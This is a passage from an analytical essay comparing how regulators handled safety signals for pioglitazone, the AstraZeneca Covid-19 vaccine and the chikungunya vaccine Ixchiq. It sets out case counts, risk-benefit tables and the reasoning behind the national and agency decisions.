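Germany's measure was much weaker. BfArM only advised against starting new patients on pioglitazone, although *Pioglitazone and bladder cancer risk*, a later meta-analysis, lists Germany among the countries that suspended it. Takeda's *Wichtige Sicherheitsinformation zu pioglitazonhaltigen Präparaten* (2011), the letter giving doctors this advice, told existing patients not to stop without consulting their doctor. The advice may not have changed much, because Germany's statutory health insurance had already stopped covering the drug on April 1, as KVMV's *Verordnungsausschluss von Medikamenten, die den Wirkstoff Pioglitazon enthalten* (2011) records. BfArM repeated its advice after EMA's opinion, in its *Dear Doctor Letter (Rote-Hand-Brief) on medicinal products containing pioglitazone*. No European decision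 could require BfArM to lift a suspension, because it had not imposed one.

### Did the Mediator scandal make France more cautious?

France was then in the middle of a scandal over benfluorex, a drug that had damaged some users' heart valves. The French company Servier had sold it to people with diabetes as Mediator until 2009. A government inspectorate had found serious failures in how France supervised medicines. Two weeks after the pioglitazone decision, the minister presented a reform intended to prevent a similar scandal (Bertrand (2011), in *Intervention de Xavier Bertrand*).

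The timing is suggestive, and there is some other evidence. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, wrote that Afssaps was "starting to draw lessons" from the scandal, but Prescrire considered pioglitazone more dangerous than useful, so it was praising a decision it agreed with. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'AFSSAPS suspend l'utilisation de la pioglitazone* quotes Daniel Vittecoq, who chaired the licensing committee's meeting, as saying that there were "grandes attentes" (high expectations) about the case and that the meeting was calm.

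The most useful evidence is that Afssaps was also acting against other drugs. *Les agences sanitaires frappées de frilosité* ("Health agencies struck by timidity"), in Le Quotidien du Médecin, lists Actos (pioglitazone) with Rivotril and Protelos among a growing number of medicines the agency had withdrawn or restricted. This could reflect new caution at the agency, but it could also mean the agency was catching up on overdue reviews.

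Other facts weigh against the Mediator explanation. In April, when the scandal was already well under way, the licensing committee declined to suspend pioglitazone until it had seen more data. Germany had no comparable scandal, yet BfArM was also stricter than EMA. French experts described the cancer risk in nearly the same words as EMA, so the scandal probably had less effect on how they read the data than on France's willingness to act before the European review and hold out afterwards. One drug cannot settle this, and a proper test would compare how Afssaps treated similar evidence before and after the scandal.

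### What the longer studies found

In an interim analysis of the Californian data up to the end of 2010, the associations between pioglitazone and bladder cancer were weaker and no longer statistically significant. *Cohort Study of Pioglitazone and Bladder Cancer in Patients with Diabetes* (Lewis, Bilker and colleagues, 2014) reported the final results, up to the end of 2012. It counted 186 bladder cancers among people who had taken pioglitazone and 1,075 among those who had not, with a hazard ratio of 1.06 (0.89–1.26). For more than four years of use, the hazard ratio was 1.16 (0.87–1.54).

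The hazard ratio was 1.29 (0.91–1.82) for people who took pioglitazone for four to six years and 0.99 (0.63–1.55) for those who took it longer. If the drug steadily caused cancer, the people who took it longest should have had the highest risk. The researchers also interviewed 464 patients with bladder cancer and 464 without, and found little sign that smoking or dangerous jobs had distorted the main result. They could not settle on one explanation for the change since the interim report. Perhaps the drug speeds up tumours that have already started, which would produce an early excess of cases that later disappears. Doctors might also have looked harder for cancer in pioglitazone users at first. The researchers thought chance was a less likely explanation.

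The final result is consistent with the French one, since any increase between 5 and 26 per cent lies within both confidence intervals. Lewis, Habel and colleagues published the study in a journal as *Pioglitazone Use and Risk of Bladder Cancer and Other Common Cancers*, and wrote that they could not exclude an increased risk. They also found more pancreatic cancer among users, with a hazard ratio of 1.41 (1.16–1.71), and slightly more prostate cancer, but could not tell whether the drug was responsible.

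Pooling more studies has not settled whether pioglitazone causes bladder cancer. *Global and Regional Effects of Bladder Cancer Risk Associated with Pioglitazone Therapy* combined 19 observational studies with 2.76 million participants and four randomised trials, but the trials included only 24 bladder cancers in total. *Pioglitazone and bladder cancer risk* describes the observational studies as inconsistent. According to the review *Anti-Diabetic Therapies and Cancer*, results vary by region and may depend on who funded the study. After an updated review, the FDA concluded that pioglitazone "may be linked" to bladder cancer and kept it on sale (FDA, 2016).

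Later evidence favours the EMA and FDA on the size of the harm. With a hazard ratio of 1.06, pioglitazone would have caused about six extra bladder cancers a year in France, rather than 20, and the suspension made 230,000 people change their treatment to prevent those cases. But France's case never depended on a large cancer risk. Even six cancers a year were too many if, as its experts judged, most of those people could do as well on another drug. The cancer studies cannot show whether that judgement was right, because none measured how patients fared after stopping pioglitazone.

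## The AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine: national halts within days in March 2021

When France stopped pioglitazone before EMA had finished its review, only Germany took a comparable step. In March 2021, more than a dozen European countries stopped using the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine within a week, again without waiting for EMA. Most of them resumed soon after EMA reassured them, but Denmark and Norway never did.

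The vaccine, later renamed Vaxzevria, uses a modified adenovirus to carry the gene for a coronavirus protein into the body. The European Commission licensed it for adults on January 29. That licence stayed in place when countries stopped giving the vaccine.

### From one Austrian batch to a wave of halts

Austria acted first, suspending a single batch on March 7 after reports of blood clots. Denmark stopped all use on March 11, and Norway stopped the same day. One person in Denmark had died, and the Danish Health Authority's *Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold* (2021) cited the precautionary principle but said it was too early to tell whether the vaccine was responsible.

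The European database then held 269 reports of clots after vaccination. Britain had sent 224 of them, and 30 came from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), where people had received over 5.5 million doses. EMA said there was no indication that the vaccine had caused the clots. Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, also saw no evidence that the vaccine had caused the Danish death (*COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, 2021).

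Both agencies were right about clots in general, since an analysis on March 8 had found no more of them than usual among vaccinated people. But clots are common, so a total count can easily hide an increase in a rare kind. The 30 European reports already contained a hint of such an increase. Seven of those patients had died, all aged between 24 and 60, according to EMA's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021).

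The pattern became clear on March 13, when Norway alerted other countries to three patients aged 30 to 49 who had both cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, and a low platelet count. The combination was very unusual because platelets help blood to clot, so a shortage of them usually goes with bleeding. Norway had vaccinated only about 122,000 people. Even at the highest background rate that EMA cited, 15.7 cases per million people a year, a group of that size would have about 0.07 cases of this type of clot in two weeks, including cases without low platelets.

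Germany stopped using the vaccine on Monday, March 15. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *FAQ* (2021) reported seven cases among 1.6 million vaccinated people, three of them fatal, when it would have expected about one. If the expected number was right, the chance of seeing seven or more was about 1 in 12,000. The institute said the number of cases had still been within the normal range on Friday, and that it received two more on Monday. This is a little puzzling, because if it already had the other five on Friday, the chance of five or more was only about 1 in 270. Either some of the five also arrived over the weekend or the institute had not yet separated this kind of clot from the rest.

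Italy, France and Spain announced halts later that day. *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, a study of 28 European countries, lists 17 EU members that had suspended the vaccine by March 16. The list includes Austria, although EMA's chronology mentions only the Austrian batch.

Britain kept using the vaccine. The MHRA and the Commission on Human Medicines reviewed the data that week and advised people to keep getting vaccinated, according to Powys Teaching Health Board's *UK regulator confirms that people should continue to receive the AstraZeneca COVID-19*. Britain had found five cases of brain clots with low platelets among roughly 11 million vaccinated people, about a tenth of the German rate. Age probably explains some of this gap, because EU countries had given the vaccine mainly to people under 60, whereas Britain had started with its oldest residents.

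EMA's safety committee gave its first conclusion on March 18. By then, about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and the committee had reviewed 18 brain clots and seven cases of clotting in many blood vessels at once. Nine of these patients had died. The committee found no increase in clots overall, said a link with the rare clots was possible but unproven, and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) reported 12 brain clots among people under 50, when EMA would have expected 1.35, and no similar excess among older people.

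Germany resumed vaccination for all adults, even though the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2021) now put the reported rate at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, twice Monday's rate. Denmark extended its pause by three weeks, and Norway also kept its pause.

### How far did governments follow each other?

Norway paused the vaccine after Denmark did, and the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Vaccination with AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 put on hold* gives the Danish death as the reason. The institute knew of a few blood clots in Norway, mainly in elderly people who often had other illnesses, and said the side effects reported there so far were expected. Norway's own alarming cases came to light only after the pause.

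Germany is harder to classify. The health minister, Jens Spahn, called the halt "a purely technical and not a political decision", according to London South East. But the German federal government's *COVID-19 vaccinations* says that halts in other countries led the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut to reassess the vaccine. Both accounts can be true if the earlier halts prompted the institute to look again and the new cases gave it a reason to stop. The institute did not follow Denmark when it halted four days earlier, so it was not simply copying. But its president, Klaus Cichutek, saw the pause as part of a joint European effort. He said it was justified to stop for a moment and compare the German findings with European data, according to SABC News' *Germany pauses AstraZeneca COVID-19 shots as a precaution*.

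Italy, France and Spain probably copied more. IamExpat's *Mixed reactions as Germany suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine* reports that they announced their decisions within hours of Germany's, which left little time for three separate reviews. But Germany's seven cases were new evidence for them too, and a government could sensibly act on a neighbour's cases without waiting for its own, so the speed of the halts doesn't show how much was imitation. Most regulators had only a weekend to form their own view before another agency acted, compared with months or years in the troglitazone and rosiglitazone cases.

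### How the estimated risk grew

Britain's count rose quickly after it decided to continue using the vaccine. The March 24 count comes from The London Economic, and the April 5 count comes from the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *MHRA provides updated information on cases of blood clots with concurrent thrombocytopenia*.

| British reports up to | Clots with low platelets | People vaccinated or doses given | Cases per million |
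|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | 5 | about 11 million | 0.5 |
| March 24 | 30 | 18.1 million | 1.7 |
| March 31 | 79 | 20.2 million | 3.9 |
| April 5 | 100 | 20.6 million | 4.9 |

The number of cases grew twentyfold while the number of vaccinations less than doubled. Some of that growth came from a wider definition, since the first five cases were all brain clots and the later totals include clots elsewhere in the body. But 50 of the 100 later cases were brain clots, ten times as many as in mid-March. Doctors now knew what to look for. The German patients had also fallen ill 4 to 16 days after vaccination, so any count missed recently vaccinated people who had yet to fall ill. By May British advisers were using a figure of 10 to 20 per million, according to the Science Media Centre. The estimate of "less than 1 in a million" that had supported Britain's decision in March was therefore too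 low by a factor of at least ten.

The EMA and the MHRA both changed their positions on April 7. The EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) reported a possible link between the vaccine and blood clots, after a review of 62 clots in the brain and 24 in the veins of the abdomen among about 25 million vaccinated people. Of these 86 cases, 18 were fatal. The MHRA (2021) also concluded that a link was possible. Of the 79 patients whose cases it reviewed, 19 had died, including 11 who were under 50.

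Britain might have moved slightly sooner. On April 4, the Commission on Human Medicines advised the MHRA on what to do. Later that day, the agency learned that AstraZeneca had compiled new worldwide data and wanted the commission to consider them before the MHRA acted, so the commission met again on April 6. This account comes from an MHRA submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

Both regulators still thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and neither restricted the licence by age. They left it to national vaccination programmes to decide who should have the vaccine.

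### One clot risk, opposite answers

In *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that studies how to explain risk, compared the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. Its figures, shown below, are per 100,000 people. Low infection means 2 new infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the British level in March 2021. Medium means 6, as in February, and high means 20, as at the peak of the winter wave.

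| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low infection | Medium infection | High infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

For people in their sixties, the vaccine prevented at least 70 admissions for every clot it caused, but for people in their twenties at the low infection rate, it caused slightly more clots than it prevented admissions.

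If people can have a different vaccine that does not cause these clots, the AstraZeneca vaccine's only advantage is the protection it gives while they wait for the other one. Among 100,000 people in their thirties who could have the other vaccine in two weeks, waiting would lead to 2.7 × 2/16, or about 0.3, extra admissions at the low infection rate, while vaccinating them now would cause 0.8 clots, so they should wait. At the medium infection rate, the same two weeks would lead to 1.0 extra admissions, so they should have the AstraZeneca vaccine now. A longer wait has the same effect as a higher infection rate. If the other vaccine were six weeks away, waiting would lead to 1.0 extra admissions even at the low rate.

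At the low infection rate, the longest wait worth accepting is about 22 weeks for people in their twenties, five weeks for those in their thirties, ten days for those in their forties and less than two days for those in their sixties. These figures are rough. They are based on the assumptions that a clot is no worse than an admission to intensive care, although more than a fifth of the British clot patients died, and that both vaccines work equally well from the day of the injection. They also leave out milder illness and the protection of other people. The Winton Centre warned that its figures soon went out of date. Later counts suggest the clot risk may have been twice as high, which would double all the acceptable waits.

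EMA's *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) made similar comparisons for Europe at three infection rates, to help national authorities decide. EMA found that benefits rose with age and the infection rate, so no single age limit could suit every country.

### Why the age limits differed

Britain's vaccine advisers, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), recommended on April 7 that people under 30 have a different vaccine. On May 7 they raised the limit to 40. The estimated risk of clots had risen by then, but the UK government also pointed to falling infections and the supply of other vaccines. Wei Shen Lim, who chaired the committee's work on Covid-19, said the advice was specific to Britain's situation and depended on infections staying under control, alternatives being available, and the programme keeping up its speed and uptake, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's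 *People under 40 years should be offered alternative to Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine*. The new limit fits the worked comparison well, since waiting a few weeks was reasonable for people in their thirties but not for those in their forties.

Germany set its age limit at 60. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that German cities stopped giving the vaccine to younger people at the end of March, less than two weeks after vaccination had resumed, when more brain clots came to light. On the British figures, that limit looks too strict for people in their fifties, but Germany had recorded a much higher clot rate. An age limit doesn't have to waste doses as long as enough older people remain unvaccinated, because a dose withheld from a 45-year-old can go to a 65-year-old, who gains more from it and runs less risk.

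Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether in April 2021. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* explains that the epidemic was under control, other vaccines were available, and most people still waiting for a vaccine were at low risk from Covid-19. Everyone aged 16 or over could still expect to be invited for vaccination by late June. The authority's director, Søren Brostrøm, said that Denmark basically agreed with the EMA about the vaccine, and that he "would not hesitate" to use it if Denmark were in the middle of a violent third outbreak and had vaccinated fewer people.

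By the tests set out at the start, Denmark and EMA did not really split. They had the same evidence and read it in much the same way, but EMA was judging whether the vaccine should be licensed anywhere in the EU, while Denmark was judging whether Danes needed it that spring.

In Norway, the government and its own experts initially disagreed. On April 15 the Norwegian Institute of Public Health recommended dropping the vaccine because so few Norwegians were dying of Covid-19 that the vaccine was more likely to kill people, particularly younger people, than the disease was. Dropping it would delay the vaccination programme by only about two weeks. The health minister, Bent Høie, declined to follow Denmark immediately and kept the pause in place. He worried that rejecting this vaccine might also mean rejecting Johnson & Johnson's, which used the same technology, and that losing both would delay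 the programme by 8 to 12 weeks, according to Science Norway's *Norway continues the pause in vaccinations with AstraZeneca*.

When an expert committee reported on May 10, Norway had recorded eight cases, four of them fatal, a rate of more than 1 in 20,000. Science Norway's *Country should not use AstraZeneca or the Johnson & Johnson vaccines* notes that this was higher than in most other countries. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap with Britain, even with so few cases. With about 122,000 people vaccinated, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 35,000 to 1 in 8,000, and even the lower end exceeds the British estimate of 10 to 20 per million. At a clot risk of 1 in 20,000 and the Winton Centre's low infection rate, people in their forties could accept a 14-week wait for another vaccine. Norway expected to have enough of the other vaccines to offer every adult a first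 dose by the third week of July, about ten weeks away.

The committee advised against using either vaccine in the national programme, but would let people choose one in special circumstances, such as visiting sick relatives in a country with many infections. Four members wanted to offer the vaccines to any volunteer, much as the FDA had left the choice of taking rosiglitazone to informed patients. The government removed the AstraZeneca vaccine that week and stored the other while it considered voluntary use.

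### What the pauses cost

The delay from a short pause did little harm. Germany's pause lasted about four days. At the Winton Centre's medium infection rate, postponing 100,000 vaccinations by four days would lead to about 1.5 extra intensive-care admissions for people in their sixties, and 0.3 for people in their thirties. These numbers would be about a third as large at the low infection rate and about three times as large in a severe wave.

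Lost trust could do more damage, because people who refuse a vaccine stay unprotected for much longer than four days. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, an event study, compared attitudes in the weeks around the suspension with those just before it. Hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension (p = 0.038), and most of the effect then faded. For *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions*, de Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 2,628 people in two rounds, shortly before the Dutch suspension and shortly after vaccination resumed. At least some of their measures of intentions, attitudes and trust did not change significantly.

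Vaccine uptake matters more than what people told interviewers. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared changes in uptake between countries that paused the vaccine in mid-March and countries that did not. It found no significant difference afterwards in first or second doses, whether it counted all vaccines or only AstraZeneca's. Countries were moving away from the AstraZeneca vaccine at a similar pace whether or not they had paused it.

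This is good evidence against the claim that the pauses themselves did lasting harm to uptake. It can't show how much harm the whole episode did, because people in countries that never paused read the same news about clots and about their neighbours' halts. If Germany's decision frightened people in Poland, the comparison would not capture that effect. None of these three studies measured infections, so any estimate of the illness caused by lost confidence would be guesswork.

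### Did the pauses reveal a real harm?

Critics of the pauses can argue that Denmark stopped using an effective vaccine during a pandemic on very little evidence. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Drug regulatory authorities are investigating reports of blood clots after AstraZeneca vaccinations* (2021) said on March 11, the day of the pause, that nothing yet showed a link between the vaccine and the clots. Denmark's first announcement mentioned only severe blood clots, which turned out to be no more common than usual. Two weeks later, the Danish Health Authority's *The decision to put vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021) described the original reports as clots with low platelets and bleeding. If Danish officials had recognised that pattern by March 11, they had a much stronger reason to pause than the one they announced.

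Defenders of the halts can reply that the harm was real and that the first reassurances had missed it. Norway's pause may also have helped detect the harm. When the Norwegian institute stopped vaccination, it asked health workers to report any previously unreported suspected clots, and three crucial reports arrived two days later. But those patients were seriously ill in hospital, so their doctors might well have reported them anyway. Britain also found cases while it continued vaccinating, but did not recognise how many there were until April.

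Continuing was still the right choice for most of the people Britain was vaccinating in March, because they were older. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in April 2026 that the vaccination programme had saved many lives, but acknowledged that side effects had seriously injured or killed some people, according to *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026) by Leigh Day, a law firm that acts for claimants. That conclusion covers every vaccine in the programme, so it doesn't settle whether people in their twenties should have had the AstraZeneca vaccine.

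A pause in vaccination is useful if regulators learn something during it and act on it, or if doctors learn to recognise the illness sooner. Otherwise everyone gets the same vaccine a few days later, and the clots are only postponed. People in Germany did learn something during the pause, because the institute told those who had been vaccinated to seek help for a persistent headache or pinpoint bleeding under the skin. But restarting on March 19 without an age limit is harder to defend than halting on March 15. EMA had just reported nine times the expected number of brain clots among people under 50 and no similar excess among older people. EMA was unsure of the normal rate, but Germany didn't need certainty to set an age limit, because it could have given the doses to older people first, as it did less than two weeks later.

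## The chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq: suspended in the United States, reopened in Europe in 2025

Regulators assessing Ixchiq, a vaccine against the chikungunya virus, had data from about 51,000 doses, with 32 reports of serious adverse events, whereas those who paused the AstraZeneca vaccine soon had data on millions of people. No study had measured how much disease Ixchiq prevented. In the summer of 2025, EMA and FDA each lifted a temporary restriction on giving it to older people. FDA suspended the vaccine's licence sixteen days after lifting its restriction.

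Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which causes fever and joint pain that can last for months or years but rarely kills. EMA's *Assessment report* (2025) puts deaths at about 0.04 per cent of cases in the 2025 outbreak on Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean that belongs to the EU, and 0.35 per cent in an earlier Brazilian outbreak. The French company Valneva makes Ixchiq from a live, weakened form of the virus. Outbreaks seemed too brief and unpredictable for an ordinary efficacy trial, so FDA and EMA relied on antibody levels. In the main trial, 98.9 per cent of volunteers reached the level that regulators thought reasonably likely to protect them. FDA approved the vaccine in November 2023 under an accelerated procedure, which obliges the company to confirm the benefit later, and the EU licensed it in June 2024.

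### Two pauses and two reopenings

By late April 2025 Réunion had more than 44,000 confirmed cases of chikungunya. France had begun a vaccination campaign there on April 7, starting with people over 65 who had chronic illnesses, because the disease was most dangerous to them. Within weeks two 84-year-olds developed severe neurological illness after vaccination, and one of them died. France then stopped vaccinating people aged 65 or over. American officials already knew of six travellers, all 67 or older, who had had serious neurological or heart problems after the vaccine. EMA barred its use in people aged 65 or over on May 7, and two days later FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 or over.

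EMA's safety committee reviewed 28 serious cases. Twenty-two of the patients were 65 or over, and 26 had at least one chronic illness. Three men aged 77 to 88 had died. By one standard scale, the vaccine was the probable cause in seven cases and a possible cause in 19. In July the committee nevertheless recommended lifting the restriction. It argued that older people also had more to gain, and that the risk varied with a person's medical history as well as age. Doctors were to give Ixchiq only to people at significant risk of infection, whatever their age.

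On August 6, FDA came to much the same position, which the two agencies shared for just over two weeks. FDA lifted its pause, limited the vaccine to adults at high risk of exposure, and used the label to advise most American travellers against it.

On August 22, FDA (2025) announced that it had suspended the licence, using its power to stop a biological product immediately. On September 12, the European Commission made EMA's more lenient recommendation binding.

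### The figures behind the suspension

Prasad, the director of FDA's centre for biological products, explained the decision in a memorandum. By August 15 FDA knew of 32 serious cases, including 21 hospitalisations and the same three deaths that EMA had considered. He divided the cases by the estimated number of doses and got one serious case per 738 doses for people aged 65 or over and one per 4,708 for younger people.

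The memorandum gives a worldwide total of 53,394 doses, but its breakdowns by age and by country each add up to 51,394. This is probably a typing error, and it does not affect the two rates, which Prasad calculated from figures in the breakdowns. A bigger problem is that Valneva estimated the doses from sales and distribution, so the true rates are higher if clinics never used some of those doses.

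Prasad's list of cases makes it possible to separate Americans from everyone else.

| Group | Estimated doses | Serious cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under 65 | 19,469 | 1 | 1 in 19,469 |
| United States, 65 and over | 3,435 | 6 | 1 in 573 |
| Other countries, under 65 | 13,480 | 6 | 1 in 2,247 |
| Other countries, 65 and over | 15,010 | 19 | 1 in 790 |

The rate among older Americans was at least as high as among older people elsewhere, so the danger was not limited to Réunion. But the FDA had only one serious report from a younger American, a 28-year-old woman with several chronic conditions, and its reviewers did not think her illness resembled chikungunya. One case is too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,500. Still, younger people were the largest group of American users, and there was little evidence that the vaccine had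 harmed them.

In July, FDA analysts had estimated how many hospitalisations the vaccine would prevent among travellers to an outbreak like Réunion's, and how many serious events it would cause. The table shows their estimates and, in the last column, the worldwide reporting rates, all per 100,000 doses.

| Length of trip | Age | Hospitalisations prevented | Serious events, as FDA assumed | Serious events, as reported |
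|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks | 12–64 | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Up to 4 weeks | 65 and over | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 6 months | 12–64 | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 6 months | 65 and over | 220 | 250 | 136 |

The assumed rates are much higher than the reported ones, and they make the vaccine look more dangerous for the young than for the old, the reverse of what the reports suggest. Prasad did not give their source. Under-reporting can explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, more than nine in ten cases among younger people and fewer than half among older people would have to have gone unreported. More likely, the analysts took their rates from clinical trials, which record every serious event in a known number of people, including events that the vaccine did not cause. Trials would be a weak basis for the older group's rate, because only 346 volunteers in the trials behind the European licence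 were 65 or over, and a single event among them would give a rate of 289 per 100,000.

For long stays, whether the vaccine does more good than harm depends on which rate is used. On FDA's assumptions, it does more harm than good in every row. On the reported rates, it still does more harm than good for short trips, but for six-month stays it prevents more hospitalisations than it causes serious events in both age groups.

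The reported rates are surely too low, though. The six-month result turns negative again if FDA received reports of fewer than about 60 per cent of serious cases among older people, or fewer than about half among younger people. Spontaneous reporting is rarely that complete. FDA's analysts also assumed that the vaccine was 97 per cent effective. Even at the reported rates, it would have to be at least 60 per cent effective in older people to break even over six months.

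Other omissions made the vaccine look worse. The analysts compared hospitalisations with all serious events, although about a third of the 32 patients did not go to hospital. They also left out long-lasting joint pain, which is much more common than hospitalisation. Pérez-Estigarribia and colleagues, whose model EMA cited, assumed 75 per cent efficacy and estimated that 2.2 million doses would have prevented 17,100 chronic cases in Paraguay's epidemic of 2022 and 2023, or nearly 800 per 100,000 doses. The same doses would have prevented only 73 deaths, or about 3 per 100,000, while the three reported deaths after Ixchiq amount to about 6 per 100,000. The vaccine may not have caused all three deaths, and all were in men over 75, so this comparison counts mainly against giving it to the very old.

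Ixchiq was therefore a poor choice for a short holiday, even during an outbreak. Nobody had good enough data to tell whether it was also a poor choice for a long stay.

Prasad was also too confident about the laboratory tests. Five patients had tested positive for the vaccine strain, which in Prasad's view made it "nearly certain" that the vaccine was responsible. But EMA's report shows that the weakened virus also circulates in the blood of healthy recipients, peaking around the third day and disappearing by the fourteenth. A positive blood test in that period proves little about what made someone ill. The evidence was much stronger for the 84-year-old who died of encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), because laboratories also found the vaccine strain in the fluid around his brain and spinal cord. Prasad counted one death among the five patients, but the case list shows two. The second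 was an 88-year-old who was vaccinated while in hospital and died of pneumonia six days later. EMA rated the vaccine as only a possible cause of his death.

### Travellers and islanders

An American tourist spends a week or two near infected mosquitoes and can choose to go somewhere else, while a resident of Réunion may be exposed for the whole outbreak, which is closer to the case of FDA's six-month traveller. For people aged 65 or over, this longer exposure raises the number of hospitalisations the vaccine prevents from 37 to 220 per 100,000. Two regulators could therefore agree that the vaccine harmed 136 in every 100,000 older people and still reasonably make different decisions, if one was considering tourists and the other residents.

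The reports from Réunion itself were worse than average, which weakens this defence of EMA. France had counted about 4,350 doses on the island. Thirteen of the serious cases were in people vaccinated in France after the campaign began who were not described as travellers. If all 13 were on Réunion, the rate was about 1 in 335, or 300 per 100,000, which is more than the 220 hospitalisations prevented. Some of these patients may have had ordinary chikungunya, because laboratories did not test everyone for the vaccine strain. The campaign also sought out people with chronic illnesses, who probably stood to gain more than the average older person. The figures therefore give EMA's decision little support, though they do not prove it wrong.

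EMA did not attempt such a calculation. It rejected Valneva's model because of problems with the data and assumptions, asked for a better one within a year, and relied on its committee's judgement in the meantime.

The committee's argument about older people is weaker than it sounds. In FDA's table, people aged 65 or over gain about five times as much from the vaccine as younger people, but their rate of serious adverse event reports is about six times as high. An age limit made sense for the AstraZeneca vaccine because the benefit rose with age while the clot risk fell. With Ixchiq, benefit and risk both rose with age, which is a fair reason to drop an age limit but also means that older people's greater need is not much of an argument for vaccinating them. EMA left doctors to decide based on each patient's health, although its committee had found no obvious pattern in which illnesses or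 medicines made the vaccine more dangerous.

### What changed inside FDA in 16 days?

In a letter to Valneva, FDA (2025) attributed the suspension to new safety information and what it already knew. A change in exposure cannot explain FDA's reversal, because American travellers ran the same risk of chikungunya on August 22 as on August 6.

The label approved on August 6 covered reports up to July 16. On August 14 the director's office asked for an updated search, which found four more serious cases, all outside the United States. Three patients were aged 70 to 82, one of whom had been hospitalized and discharged, according to ContagionLive (2025). The fourth was a 55-year-old man whose only known illness was high blood pressure. Four days after vaccination he had fever, headache, eye pain and sensitivity to light, which suggested meningitis or encephalitis. The FDA had no virus test results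 for him, and he was recovering by August 20.

Prasad put great weight on this man's case, which he took as confirmation that the vaccine could seriously harm relatively healthy people of any age. But the FDA already had six serious reports from people under 65, and it had classed five of them as resembling chikungunya. One of those five was a 48-year-old with no other reported illness. In the trials before approval, chikungunya-like reactions had been about as common in younger adults (12.2 per cent) as in older ones (10.7 per cent). A possible brain infection in a middle-aged man is worrying, but the four new cases changed the overall picture very little. On the same number of doses, they raised the rate from 1 in 838 to 1 in 738 among older people, and from about 1 in 5,500 to 1 in 4,700 among younger ones.

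Prasad's other main argument was that nobody had shown the vaccine to work, and that its true efficacy might be "even nil". FDA had also run its calculations with effectiveness between 25 and 90 per cent, and they broadly showed net harm even in a year-long epidemic. Zero efficacy seems unlikely for a vaccine that produces so many neutralising antibodies. Prasad was right that the level of efficacy was unknown, but it had been just as unknown in November 2023 and on August 6. FDA's staff had also already cited the analysis in the July table when they approved the new label, so the agency used the same unfavourable figures first to justify a warning and then to justify a suspension.

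The centre's leadership had also changed. On August 4 staff briefed George Tidmarsh, the acting director, on the new label, but by August 22 Prasad was director. The director's office had asked for the updated search, and Prasad wrote the memorandum and made the decision himself. Most likely, he wanted more proof of benefit than those who had approved the label, and the four reports prompted him to act. This can only be an inference, since Tidmarsh might also have changed course on learning of the 55-year-old. But FDA had been similarly divided over rosiglitazone, when two of its offices reviewed the same file and wanted opposite outcomes.

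The suspension is easier to defend as a decision about an unproven vaccine for healthy people than as a response to new evidence. FDA had already advised most American travellers not to get Ixchiq, and CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns* notes that Ixchiq was one of two chikungunya vaccines on the market. Neither Prasad nor EMA's committee compared the two. If the other vaccine was safer, that would have been a better argument for suspension than most of Prasad's.

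### Valneva's reply and outside advice

On August 21 FDA asked Valneva to voluntarily stop distributing the vaccine, much as it had asked Warner-Lambert to withdraw troglitazone. Valneva did not indicate that it would, and FDA suspended the licence the next day. Thomas Lingelbach, Valneva's chief executive, said the company would keep supplying every country where the vaccine was licensed, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Valneva Faces US FDA Suspension of IXCHIQ® Vaccine Licence*. A dispute put little of the company's revenue at risk, since Ixchiq accounted for €7.5 million of the €91 million in sales it had reported.

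Outside advisers had mostly recommended caution for older people, not a general halt. In April CDC's vaccine advisers urged care in vaccinating travellers over 65, after at least one vaccine safety specialist found a link between the vaccine and the American cases plausible. France's health authority, the Haute Autorité de Santé, recommended stopping vaccination only for people aged 65 and over. This advice was closer to FDA's position on August 6 than on August 22, but the advisers gave it before most of the 32 reports had arrived.

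### Later decisions

FDA never reinstated the American licence. In January 2026 it also put Valneva's application to run trials of the vaccine on hold, after a younger adult abroad fell seriously ill following three simultaneous vaccinations, one of them with Ixchiq. Valneva (2026) acknowledged that a link was plausible, though unproven, and withdrew both the trial application and the licence application. FDA revoked the licence at the company's request on January 29 (FDA, *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment*, 2026), so the case formally ended as a voluntary withdrawal, although it had begun with an immediate suspension.

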